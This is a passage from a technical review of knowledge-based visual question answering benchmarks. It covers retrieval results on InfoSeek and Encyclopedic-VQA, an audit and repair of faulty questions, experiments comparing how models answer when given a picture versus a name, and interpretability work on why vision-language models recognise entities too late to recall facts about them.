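Retrieval roughly doubled the scores of small open models. As on OK-VQA, adding KBMR to OMGM raised scores, from 43.5% to 50.8% on InfoSeek and from 49.7% to 55.0% on Encyclopedic-VQA. MM-R2's InfoSeek score is slightly higher than the 2023 oracle score. An oracle score is therefore an upper limit only for the reader it was measured with, and a better reader can exceed it without being given the entity.

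Accuracy on two-hop questions has also improved a lot. These questions require a fact about one entity to identify a second, such as asking for the population of the lion's main competitor for food. In 2023, PaLM with Google Lens answered 22.8% of them correctly. Wu and colleagues report that ProMSA scores 52.6% on all questions and 52.2% on single-hop ones. If "all" means the full test set, its accuracy on two-hop questions must be about 54%, which suggests that searching in several steps helped a lot.

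#### Finding the article and using it

The two datasets now seem to be difficult for different reasons. UniHEAR ranked the correct article first for 65.2% of InfoSeek questions but answered only 38.6% correctly. On Encyclopedic-VQA, it ranked the correct article first for 49.5% of questions but answered 56.1% correctly, partly because it also uses sections from lower-ranked articles. Finding the correct article is harder in Encyclopedic-VQA because systems search two million articles, compared with InfoSeek's usual 100,000.

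The low InfoSeek score may be partly due to wording, since InfoSeek is stricter about how answers are phrased and UniHEAR's reader had no special training. When the researchers switched to a reader that another group had fine-tuned for this kind of task, the InfoSeek score rose to 44.1%, but the Encyclopedic-VQA score fell to 50.4%. The two readers use different language models, so training may not be the only cause of these changes.

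Training made a larger difference in *Reason Before You Retrieve*. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 22.1% on InfoSeek from memory, but only 11.2% when given MM-R2's search tool without training. After training on worked examples of searches, it scored 53.8%. Those examples could have taught it both how to search and how to phrase its answers, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

On Encyclopedic-VQA, recognition still matters most. Averaging the figures in *Ground Then Rank* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an accuracy of about 87% when the system identified the right entity and 26% when it did not. The 2023 prototype's figures were similar, at 82% and 21%, although Ma and colleagues used an easier subset of questions whose answers were known to be available.

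Their experiments also show that a model can recognise more entities than it can name. On that subset, GPT-5.2 named the correct entity for 23.4% of questions, but picked it out for 58.0% when given a list of candidates. With the list, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 25.5% to 40.2% on the same subset, and from 45.8% to 73.2% on a similar subset of InfoSeek.

The method also gives the model a measure of how closely each candidate's picture matches, so some of the improvement could come from the search program. But that program included the correct entity in its top 20 for 48.8% of all Encyclopedic-VQA questions and ranked it first for only 13.4%, or about 27% of the questions where it was on the list. Both models must therefore have done some of the recognition themselves.

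#### Larger models and web search

The scores of the small open models in the table give little indication of what the largest models know. *Search-RSI* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 61.7% on InfoSeek, GPT-4o 52.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.9%, all without search. With search tools, GPT-5 reached 65.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.0%. GPT-5.5, apparently also with search, scored 79.6%, and the Search-RSI system scored 78.6%.

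These scores are probably not comparable with those in the table. Papers on search systems often use a sample of 2,000 questions and have a language model grade the answers, as *OpenVLHarness* (2026) describes. MMSearch-R1, which appears in both kinds of comparison, scored 55.1% in *Search-RSI* but 39.7% when Wu and colleagues replaced its web search with a local one. The 15-point difference could come from the search engine, the questions or the grading.

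GPT-5's results with and without search are easier to compare because they come from the same paper. Search added less than four points. If the grading is reasonably accurate, GPT-5 could already answer most of these questions from the picture and its weights.

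## Repairing InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA: how faulty questions changed the scores

The 2023 systems missed about half of InfoSeek's questions even when given the correct article, and errors in the dataset may explain some of those misses. In *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, Qian Ma, S M Rayeed and colleagues audited InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, corrected many of the questions and answers, and ran the same systems on the original and corrected versions.

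The auditors argue that a score on these datasets measures the use of outside knowledge only if three conditions hold. The supplied source must contain the annotated answer or enough information to work it out. The question must have only one answer. The system must also have to work out which entity in the image the question is about, which is too easy if the image shows a single obvious one.

Their comparison centres on four retrieval systems:

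- EchoSight, from *EchoSight* (Yan and Xie, 2024), finds 20 articles with similar pictures, then uses a trained ranking program to pick the section that best fits the picture and question.
- IBA ("identify before answer") is the method of Ma and colleagues in which a VLM picks from a list of candidate names. It keeps three entities, and an ordinary text-ranking program chooses a section from their articles.
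- ReflectiVA, which Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Augmenting Multimodal LLMs with Self-Reflective Tokens for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering*, is a VLM trained to label each retrieved passage as relevant or irrelevant and answer from the relevant ones.
- Wiki-PRF, from *Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2025), uses a VLM trained with rewards for correct answers. It can caption, crop or flip the picture to run further searches, and then condenses what it finds.

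### Answers that the articles don't support

In a first pass, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B checked whether the article about each entity supported the annotated answer. It found no support for about 22% of InfoSeek's answers and 1% of Encyclopedic-VQA's. For example, InfoSeek gives the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial as 10 feet, but the supplied article doesn't mention it, so a system could find the right article, interpret it correctly and still get no credit.

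The auditors attribute the difference to InfoSeek's use of Wikidata for its answers, when the systems have only Wikipedia to search.

The 22% figure conflicts with the original InfoSeek paper. Chen and colleagues filtered out answers missing from the articles, then checked 200 of the remaining answers by hand and found 97% of them in the articles. The figures may differ because the filter looked for matching words and numbers, which may appear in an article without supporting the answer. For example, InfoSeek gives 1916 as the year the Nuremberg Palace of Justice officially opened, but the article states only that construction lasted from 1909 to 1916.

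The audited articles may also differ from the original ones. Chen and colleagues did not release the 100,000 articles that their systems searched, so the audit uses a replacement set that Yan and Xie assembled from Encyclopedic-VQA's articles. Some of the "unsupported" facts may therefore have been in the original articles. The 22% describes InfoSeek as many researchers now use it, which may be worse than the original dataset. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) instead builds its article sets from a copy of Wikipedia that Chen and colleagues did provide.

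Oracle tests by other groups fit the audit's finding only loosely. Given the correct article, ReflectiVA answered 75.2% of Encyclopedic-VQA's single-hop questions and 57.6% of InfoSeek's, while Hong and colleagues' Wiki-PRF reached 65.8% on InfoSeek. Missing facts could explain most of ReflectiVA's 18-point gap, but so could InfoSeek's stricter grading. In the same experiments by Cocchi and colleagues, a text-only model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, read the full correct article and scored 73.6% on Encyclopedic-VQA but only 14.5% on InfoSeek, a gap much too large for missing facts alone to explain.

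### Questions with several reasonable answers

The audit classed 47% of InfoSeek's questions and 59% of Encyclopedic-VQA's as ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or width. "In which country or region does this animal live?" could be answered "United States" or "North America", but the annotation might match only one. Missing detail about place was the most common problem in both datasets, affecting 30.3% of InfoSeek's questions and 27.5% of Encyclopedic-VQA's.

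Templates caused many of these problems. A single template has to work for hundreds of plants or buildings, so it leaves out details that a person asking about one of them would probably include.

### The four repair steps

The repair procedure first checks whether the evidence supports each answer. For InfoSeek, two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V3.2, read the entity's article section by section. If neither finds support for the answer, the procedure removes the question.

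Next, if an annotated answer conflicts with the article, DeepSeek-V3.2 replaces the answer with the value in the text. The question is dropped if the text contains no usable value.

Ambiguous questions are then edited as little as possible so that only one answer is correct. One Encyclopedic-VQA question asked when a bird's mating period is, and the annotated answer was "Spring". The article also mentions late April to June, so a system could reasonably have answered with months. The revised question asks in which season the mating period falls.

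A final check confirms that the new wording doesn't reveal the answer, the article still supports it, and no other answer fits.

These steps left 58,285 of InfoSeek's 71,335 validation questions (81.7%) and all 4,750 Encyclopedic-VQA questions. The auditors checked 100 of the removed InfoSeek questions by hand and report that models got none of them right. This is slightly odd, because Qwen2.5-VL can answer about a fifth of InfoSeek without any article. The dataset's answers to some of the removed questions may have been wrong as well as unsupported.

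Two annotators at PhD-student level then answered a sample of the repaired questions using only the relevant passage. They matched the annotated answer on 92.9% of 475 Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 91.5% of 200 InfoSeek questions. These figures suggest that the repaired questions are mostly sound. They don't measure how much the repair improved the questions, because the audit reports no such test of the originals. Some faults remained, including the one in the Nuremberg question.

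### Scores before and after

The InfoSeek scores below compare the original and repaired versions of 1,924 questions that remained after filtering, with the same pictures, so the removed questions don't affect the comparison. The repair reworded 76.1% of these questions and changed the answers for 38.8% of them. In Encyclopedic-VQA, it reworded 48.5% of the questions and changed only 2.9% of the answers.

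| System | InfoSeek, original | InfoSeek, repaired | Encyclopedic-VQA, original | Encyclopedic-VQA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| IBA | 34.5% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 42.7% |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3% | 38.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| EchoSight | 30.9% | 37.2% | 40.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no retrieval | 21.4% | 28.3% | 21.9% | 21.9% |

Repairing InfoSeek's faulty questions raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by almost seven points, with no change to the model and no access to the articles. Anyone who used the original score to measure the model's stored facts would have mistaken those points for missing knowledge. The faults also made retrieval look more useful than it was. Wiki-PRF, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL, outscored the model without retrieval by 23.5 points before the repair and 15.3 points after.

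Some of Qwen's gain may come from easier guessing, since a question that asks for a season has only four likely answers. But rewriting doesn't always make questions easier, since Qwen's score on Encyclopedic-VQA did not change even though nearly half of the questions did. That dataset's grading also accepts paraphrases, which may be why its many ambiguous questions lowered scores so little.

Clearer wording seems to have mattered more than corrected answers. The auditors looked at 664 InfoSeek questions for which EchoSight had chosen a section about the right entity. EchoSight's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1% where only the question had changed, and from 34.0% to 45.2% where both the question and the answer had changed. On the 70 questions where only the answer had changed, accuracy went from 44.2% to 44.3%.

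The corrected answers may have made so little difference because InfoSeek's usual grading rule allows a tolerance for numbers. In one of the audit's examples, a McLaren sports car weighs 1,302 kg in the annotation and 1,301 kg in the article. In another, the annotation is a range of 112 to 158 days and the article's figure is 131. Under the usual rule, the article's figure would have counted as correct in both cases.

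### How far to trust the new ranking

On the original InfoSeek questions, ReflectiVA led IBA by 37.3% to 34.5%. After the repair, IBA led by 42.4% to 38.1%. Wiki-PRF stayed in first place, but its lead over IBA shrank from 10.4 points to 1.2, or about 23 questions. The auditors suggest that researchers relying on the original scores could pay for expensive training when a better-organised search would work as well.

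Three of the audit's five authors have a conflict of interest because they also developed IBA, which gained the most. But the repair also raised the scores of EchoSight, which comes from an unrelated group, by 6.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL by 6.9.

Training is a more likely explanation. ReflectiVA learned from InfoSeek's original questions and answers, and Wiki-PRF's training rewarded it for matching the original answers. Both could have learned which of several reasonable answers InfoSeek usually counted as correct. IBA had no such training, and EchoSight's ranking program had trained only on Encyclopedic-VQA. Clearer questions would help IBA and EchoSight more, because they would no longer lose points for giving a reasonable answer that InfoSeek didn't accept.

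The reversal is less certain, because IBA already led ReflectiVA by 37.8% to 36.4% when Ma and colleagues tested both on the full, unrepaired validation set. They graded text answers with a model that accepts paraphrases, while the audit used InfoSeek's stricter matching. The two systems' ranking therefore depends on the grading or the sample of questions, as well as on the faulty questions.

The audit's results for numerical questions are also inconsistent. Wiki-PRF scored 52.9% on 223 repaired numerical questions in the main comparison, but 1.6% on a subset of them in a later experiment. The percentages in that experiment fit a subset of 189 questions. Even if Wiki-PRF had answered all 34 omitted questions correctly, it should still have scored about 44% on the rest, so the two experiments probably graded numbers differently. This inconsistency doesn't invalidate IBA's rise, because IBA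 also overtook ReflectiVA on the 1,604 questions with names or other words as answers. IBA rose from 33.0% to 39.4% on those questions, while ReflectiVA fell from 36.4% to 35.5%.

The repairs relied on language models to determine which answers the articles supported and to reword the questions, so the exact shares of faulty questions are uncertain. The change in Qwen2.5-VL's score is harder to dismiss, even if some of the edits were unnecessary. On the same pictures, the model scored a third higher after the wording and annotations changed, and people agreed with about nine in ten of the new answers.

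### Two entities in one picture

To test the condition about images, the auditors placed a second picture beside the original. If both pictures showed the same kind of thing, such as two lakes, they added a cue such as "on the right" to the question. If the second picture showed something different, such as a lizard when the original showed a lake, they left the question unchanged.

The initial search ranked the right article first for 43.5% of the repaired InfoSeek questions. Adding a second entity to the picture lowered this to 14.7% when it was the same kind of thing as the first and 20.4% when it was a different kind. Putting two pictures side by side also changes the layout, so the auditors ran two controls, one with a blank panel and one with a second copy of the original picture. The table covers only the questions in this experiment.

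| Picture | InfoSeek, right article first | Encyclopedic-VQA, right article first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.1% | 12.8% |
| Original and a copy of itself | 36.9% | 9.9% |
| Original and a blank panel | 26.2% | 6.3% |
| Original and a different kind of entity | 20.4% | 2.9% |
| Original and the same kind of entity | 14.7% | 3.5% |

The blank panel alone lowered the InfoSeek figure by 16.9 points, more than half the drop with either kind of second entity. Layout therefore accounts for much of the effect, though a second entity makes the search even harder.

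The drop is also weak evidence of whether VLMs understand a phrase like "on the right", because the initial search doesn't use the question. It turns the whole picture into one vector and looks for similar pictures. If the search were equally likely to match either of two entities, the correct article would come first about half as often as before, or for roughly 21.5% of InfoSeek questions. The result for different kinds of entity is close to that.

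Later steps use the question, so they could have recovered the right entity, but they mostly failed to. IBA's accuracy on InfoSeek fell from 40.1% to about 21.5% with either kind of second entity. EchoSight fell from 38.7% to between 15.9% and 17.8%, and Wiki-PRF from 43.9% to between 23.6% and 25.9%. People still answered 86.0% of a sample correctly when the second entity was of the same kind and 89.5% when it was of a different kind, but they had the article about the right entity, which made it easier to tell which one the question meant.

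Wiki-PRF can crop the picture to the relevant part before searching again, so it should have coped best. But it used its cropping tool less often than on the original pictures, 266 or 212 times across the 1,604 questions compared with 383. The auditors suspect this is because its training rewarded correct final answers but gave no separate reward for finding the right article.

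## Asking for the same fact by picture and by name

When a model gets a picture question wrong, an oracle-name test, which names the pictured object in the question, can show whether the model lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it. If the model dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 when the question names it, but not when a photograph shows it, the model has the fact, and the error must come from how it processes the image.

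The model might still have failed to recognise the tower, so researchers ask it to name what each picture shows and discard the pictures it gets wrong. Any gap that remains between the picture questions and the name questions arises somewhere between recognising the subject and recalling the fact.

### The same model, with and without the name

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* They took pictures from four existing collections, covering landmarks, dishes, everyday categories such as beetles and trains, and handwritten digits. For everything except the digits, a language model wrote the questions and answers, partly from Wikipedia. For example, one question is what sauce often goes with oysters, and the picture version refers to the food in the image without naming it.

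Each of seven VLMs, including GPT-4o, was tested only on questions for which it named the pictured thing correctly, answered correctly when it had both the name and the picture, and answered incorrectly when it had neither. The models were right 84.70% of the time on average when given the name and an uninformative image, such as random pixels, but only 42.05% of the time when given the picture without the name.

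The questions behind this halving were selected in a way that favours names. The models had already answered each question once with the name in it, and the researchers had removed those that a model could guess without the name or picture. A name can also reveal part of the answer, as when a question asks which city the Gateway of India is in. The loss would probably be smaller on a less selected set of questions.

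The digit problems also widen the gap. On problems such as "the digit in the image + 17", the models scored 98.66% when the question contained the digit and 31.28% when only the picture did. Without these problems, the averages are about 80% and 46% if each dataset counts equally. But adding 17 to a digit requires no encyclopedic fact, so the difficulty of using what a picture shows is not limited to knowledge-based questions.

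Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues had already run a similar comparison with less selective questions in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024). Their dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two questions about each, such as who a person's spouse is. They kept the entities that a model could name, whether or not it knew the answers.

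| Model | Entities named correctly | Accuracy by picture | Accuracy by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

The LLaVA models, which join an existing image encoder to an existing language model with fairly little extra training, lost between 12 and 18 points, while Qwen2-VL lost only 4.3. Each model answered questions about a different set of entities, so the gap within a row is more meaningful than differences in accuracy between rows.

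When asked about a person's spouse, parent or child, the models often answered with the name of the person in the picture. They had evidently recognised the person but did not go on to identify the relative. Pictures occasionally helped, as when an athlete's French team shirt suggested that the athlete speaks French. Such clues make the measured gap slightly smaller than the loss it is meant to capture.

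### Comparing a VLM with its own language model

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 VLMs with the language models inside them. The researchers collected 15,000 pictures from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write a question about the entity in each. They asked each VLM to name the entities first, discarding the pictures it got wrong, until it had 1,000 valid questions. The VLM then answered these questions from the pictures, and its language model answered them from the entities' names.

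Some VLMs learn from text and images together from the start and have no separate language model. For these, the comparison is apparently between the same model's answers when given a name and when given a picture. The last two columns give the scores when the model was also prompted to reason in words.

| VLM | By name | By picture | By name, with reasoning | By picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
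| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 41% | 24% | 45% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36% | 31% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
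| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 71% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures than with names. The LLaVA models dropped 11 to 18 points, but some of the other drops were small enough that chance could explain them, such as two points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two Gemma models scored the same either way, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did four points better with pictures.

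The five models that learned from text and images together lost at most four points. Most models that add vision to a finished language model lost more, including Pixtral-Large, which lost 12 points despite its 124 billion parameters. The Qwen models are also built this way but had smaller losses. Venhoff and colleagues think this is because they were then trained on more than four trillion tokens of mixed data. If so, the amount of joint training matters more than how the parts are connected.

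Comparing a VLM with a separate language model is complicated because learning to use images also changes the stored facts. Qwen2.5-VL-72B may have learned new facts, and the LLaVA models may have forgotten some. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation for LLaVA-1.5-7B, because in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the same trained model answered both versions of each question and did 17.7 points worse with pictures.

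### How late recognition can miss a stored fact

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers in order (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. A later layer cannot send anything back to an earlier one during the same pass.

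Suppose the question contains the words "Eiffel Tower". In the early layers, the MLPs add facts about the tower to the vectors of those words. In the middle and late layers, attention carries the requested fact to the last token of the prompt, and the model answers 1889.

When a LLaVA model is instead given a photograph of the tower, the visual tokens enter the first layer in a form very unlike the vectors for words. Venhoff and colleagues measured an average similarity between 0.06 and 0.08, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. The visual tokens become more like words as they move through the layers, but the model has nothing equivalent to "Eiffel Tower" until around the middle of the stack. By then, the early MLPs that would have added the construction date have already run. The remaining layers can produce the tower's name, but they are poorly placed to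 look up the date.

Cohen and colleagues had suggested a simpler version of this explanation, in which recognition uses so many layers that too few remain for recall. Venhoff and colleagues argue that it matters which layers remain, because the early ones do most of the lookup.

Early layers are probably just one way for a model to recall a fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of questions that require several facts in a row, finds that language models recall facts across tokens as well as across layers, and that the accumulated context guides recall at later positions. The LLaVA models must have some other way to recall facts, since they still answer many picture questions correctly.

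### Interventions inside the models

Cohen and colleagues tested at which layer the identity of a pictured entity reaches the rest of the prompt. They ran a model on two pictures, such as one of LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo, replaced the first picture's vectors with the second's at a chosen layer, and checked which entity the model named. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a swap at any layer up to the 14th made the model name the second entity every time. The original entity became the more common answer only when the swap came after about layer 20. This crossover was at layer 17 in one version of LLaVA-MORE and layer 24 in the other. In all three models, the information that decided the answer moved from the picture's vectors to the rest of the prompt in the second half of the layers.

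Venhoff and colleagues studied where the models look up a fact by adding noise to the entity's name or picture and estimating which layers' outputs mattered most for the answer. In the language models, these were the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last token. Three LLaVA models used only the later group when they answered from pictures. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose performance drops little or not at all with pictures, used both groups.

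The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict what a picture shows from a layer's vectors. The probes did poorly in the early layers of the LLaVA models and improved sharply from the middle onwards, while in Gemma and Qwen they did well at every layer. However, the pictures were sorted into 50 general categories. A model might represent a picture as "tower" in an early layer and as "Eiffel Tower" only much later, and these probes would not detect the delay.

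In the most direct test of the missing lookup, Venhoff and colleagues used questions that a LLaVA model got wrong but its language model got right, 100 for each LLaVA model. They took the output of the language model's early MLPs as it processed the entity's name and copied it into the VLM's early layers. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same output to random positions. They tried several ranges of layers and reported the best one, so 35% is probably somewhat too high.

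The copied material probably contains the fact itself, so the experiment is good evidence of what the LLaVA models are missing but weaker evidence that late recognition is the cause. Another intervention, back-patching, tests the timing more directly. It feeds the picture's vectors from later layers into earlier ones, so that the early MLPs process the picture again. In the LLaVA models, it corrected only 13% of the answers. For the two smaller models, the vectors came from layers 6 to 16, where recognition may have been incomplete.

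One result from Cohen and colleagues also counts against the idea that late recognition alone causes the gap. They froze the picture's vectors at an early layer and checked which entities a model could still name. If the idea were right, the gap should have been smaller for these entities. In one version of LLaVA-MORE it was larger, at 18.2 points compared with 15.4 for entities that needed more layers, and the other version showed a similar pattern. They suggest that the identity was present in the picture's vectors but reached the words of the question too late to be useful.

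#### A false statement in the prompt

An experiment with a different purpose gives the timing account better support. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) put a false statement in the prompt, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the entity by name or by picture. When they named a building, Gemma 3 12B gave the country stored in its weights in 2% of cases and otherwise mostly followed the prompt. When they showed a picture of it instead, the model gave the stored country in 83% of cases. This was the study's largest difference between names and pictures, and some kinds of fact, such as birth years, showed almost no difference.

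Paraselli and colleagues again explain this by timing. When the question contains a name, attention finds the conflicting statement early and suppresses the MLPs that would supply the stored fact. The model recognises a picture too late for this to happen, so the MLPs still supply the stored fact. When the researchers moved the picture's vectors from later layers into the first layer, models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and Ministral 3 families gave the stored answer much less often, at rates close to those for questions with names.

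These findings partly conflict with those of Venhoff and colleagues. Paraselli and colleagues found that the early and middle MLPs do supply facts about pictured entities, and that recognition appears to be late even in the two model families where the probes had found it early. Selection explains part of the difference, because Paraselli and colleagues kept only cases that a model could already answer correctly from the picture. Recognition may also come early enough in these models to trigger a lookup but too late to connect the picture with a sentence elsewhere in the prompt.

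### Writing the name down

If late recognition causes the problem, a model should do better when it writes the entity's name before answering, because the name then passes through all the layers as ordinary text. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by prompting each VLM to describe the picture, identify the entity, summarise facts about it, and then answer.

With reasoning, the average gap between names and pictures fell from 6.6 points to 2.8. The language models also improved, so only the part of a VLM's gain that exceeds its language model's matters. Pixtral-12B gained 12 points, while its language model gained four. LLaVA-1.5-13B closed half of its gap, but the three smaller LLaVA models benefited little, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point. Venhoff and colleagues attribute that loss to less orderly answers.

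Other experiments have found less benefit from step-by-step reasoning. In the false-statement test, the three models that Paraselli and colleagues tried still had gaps of 16 to 31 points when they reasoned this way. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" in multiple-choice exam questions with pictures. All 42 models tested did worse on the rewritten questions, by between 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Asking ordinary models to reason did not reliably narrow the gap, but models trained to reason lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others.

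Hua and colleagues did not require each model to recognise each picture, so their gap includes failures of recognition, which probably account for most of it. The loss was much smaller when the pictures showed the missing word in print, and adding blank pictures to the original text changed scores by no more than a point. The experiment therefore shows that newer models still do worse with pictures than with words, but it is weak evidence about recall. Venhoff and colleagues' prompt also told the model to identify the entity, and this instruction may matter more than reasoning in general.

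### Detecting a failure before the answer

Ashok and colleagues tried to predict from a model's internal state whether it would fail to connect a picture with a fact it had learned. They trained a probe on vectors from the 20th layer of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B. On their four datasets, the probe distinguished failures from successes with 92.55% to 99.34% accuracy, compared with 55% to 68% for a method based on the model's confidence in its own words.

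These figures may be too optimistic. The dataset pairs each question with five pictures of the same thing. If some of the five were used to train the probe and others to test it, the probe could have learned which questions the model tends to miss. The test also included only one kind of failure, because the filters had removed the others.

On OK-VQA, where a model can be wrong for many reasons, the probe's accuracy was 64.32%, only four points better than the confidence method. The probe was still of some practical use. A system that used it to choose which questions to answer attempted 66.6% of them with an error rate of 39.2%, compared with 58.0% and 42.1% for the confidence method.

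Vo and colleagues trained probes on a wider range of failures and got a more modest result. Once a model had recognised an entity, their best probe could predict fairly well whether the model would answer correctly, scoring 62.7 out of 100, against 29.6 for random guessing. The probe could barely tell a missing fact from one that the model would produce if the question named the entity, scoring 53.5 against 49.8 for random guessing. Probes can therefore flag an unreliable answer, but so far they are a poor substitute for asking again with the entity's name.

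### How much ignorance a low score establishes

A model can recognise an entity, have the fact and still give the wrong answer. A low score on knowledge-based questions therefore does not show that the model lacks the facts, even if it recognised every entity.

This affects the formula A = r·k + (1 − r)·g, in which *k* is a model's accuracy on questions about entities it recognises. Let *s* be its accuracy on those questions when it reads the name, and *u* the share of those correct answers that it also gives from the picture. If a model rarely answers from a picture what it cannot answer from a name, then

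k = s·u

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on PopVQA, the picture score *k* is 0.276 and the name score *s* is 0.453, so *u* is about 0.61. For Qwen2-VL, *u* is about 0.91. Leaving lucky guesses aside, LLaVA lacks at most about 55% of the facts, since it answers the rest correctly when given the name. Based on the picture score alone, it would appear to lack 72%.

Missing facts are still the larger problem in most of these tests. Vo and colleagues examined questions that models answered wrongly even after recognising the entity. Adding the entity's name corrected roughly a third of these errors on PopVQA and a smaller share on questions about species. Faulty questions, as well as missing facts, account for some of the remaining errors.

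The proportion also depends on how obscure the facts are. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks built on databases of facts. The model answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. Adding related facts about the entity as text raised the scores to 15% and 22%. On questions like these, a low score mostly reflects facts the model cannot recall however it is asked, or an answer key that accepts too few answers.

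### Cultural concepts that models can describe but not recognise

Holding recognition fixed leaves out cases where a model knows about something but fails to recognise it. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, looked for such cases among 1,090 dishes, instruments, festivals and other cultural concepts from 14 regions. One of the concepts is the nadaswaram, a wind instrument played at weddings. They asked 11 models to describe each concept from its name, to name it from pictures, and to answer the same encyclopedic questions about it when given its name and when given a picture.

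| Model | Describes it from the name | Names it from a picture | Encyclopedic questions, by name | Encyclopedic questions, by picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.9% | 25.7% | 38.9% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 36.3% | 47.1% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2% | 31.9% | 31.1% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 43.1% | 52.2% | 33.7% |
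| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 44.6% | 67.7% | 40.2% |

GPT-5.2 could describe nine in ten concepts but named fewer than half from pictures. Describing is easier, since a short description of a nadaswaram can be vague, while naming one requires producing a rare word. The encyclopedic questions make a fairer comparison because they change only whether the concept is named or pictured. GPT-5.2 scored 27.5 points lower on these questions when a picture replaced the name.

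Larger models did not close the gap. Descriptions improved by 21 points from the smallest Qwen model in the table to the largest, while recognition improved by less than two. More text may teach a model about a rare instrument without giving it many pictures to learn from.

A model is more likely to recognise a concept if it can describe it. GPT-5.2 recognised 41.0% of the concepts it could describe and 18.8% of the others. Nikandrou and colleagues emphasise that the correlation between the two abilities is weak, at 0.18 for GPT-5.2, and does not strengthen in larger models. But GPT-5.2 failed to describe very few concepts, which would keep the correlation low even if the abilities were fairly closely linked. The 22-point difference in recognition rates is easier to interpret and is similar to the differences for several smaller models.

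A model may also connect a picture with some facts without being able to name what the picture shows. If GPT-5.2 could answer only about the concepts it named, and knew those and the rest equally well, it would have scored about 30% (0.446 × 0.677) on the encyclopedic questions with pictures, but it scored 40.2%. It may know more about the concepts it recognises, or visible details may be enough to suggest some answers.

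Nikandrou and colleagues then edited three of the smaller models to name concepts they had missed. Most editing methods succeeded almost every time on the picture used for the edit. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, retraining the last layer of the language model raised accuracy on those pictures to 100%, and the model also named the concept in 62.4% of other pictures. It still correctly answered only 17.4% of the encyclopedic questions about the pictured concepts. In a sample of such questions, editing this model corrected 40 wrong answers, made 25 right answers wrong, and left 370 unchanged.

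The late-arrival account may explain this, because most of the methods change the second half of the language model, so the corrected name would appear only after the layers that look up facts. A method that changes the connector, which comes before the language model, scored only two to five points higher than retraining the last layer, and these models may not have known many of the facts anyway. The best scores on these questions, 17% to 28%, came from a method that puts worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, which probably gives the model the concept's name in words.

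## ViQuAE and reasoning models: failing to recognise or failing to recall

Most of the models compared so far answered straight away, but newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. Min and colleagues examined whether these reasoning models fail more often at recognition or at recall, using ViQuAE, a dataset of trivia questions in which a picture replaces the name of the subject.

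### Trivia questions with the names removed

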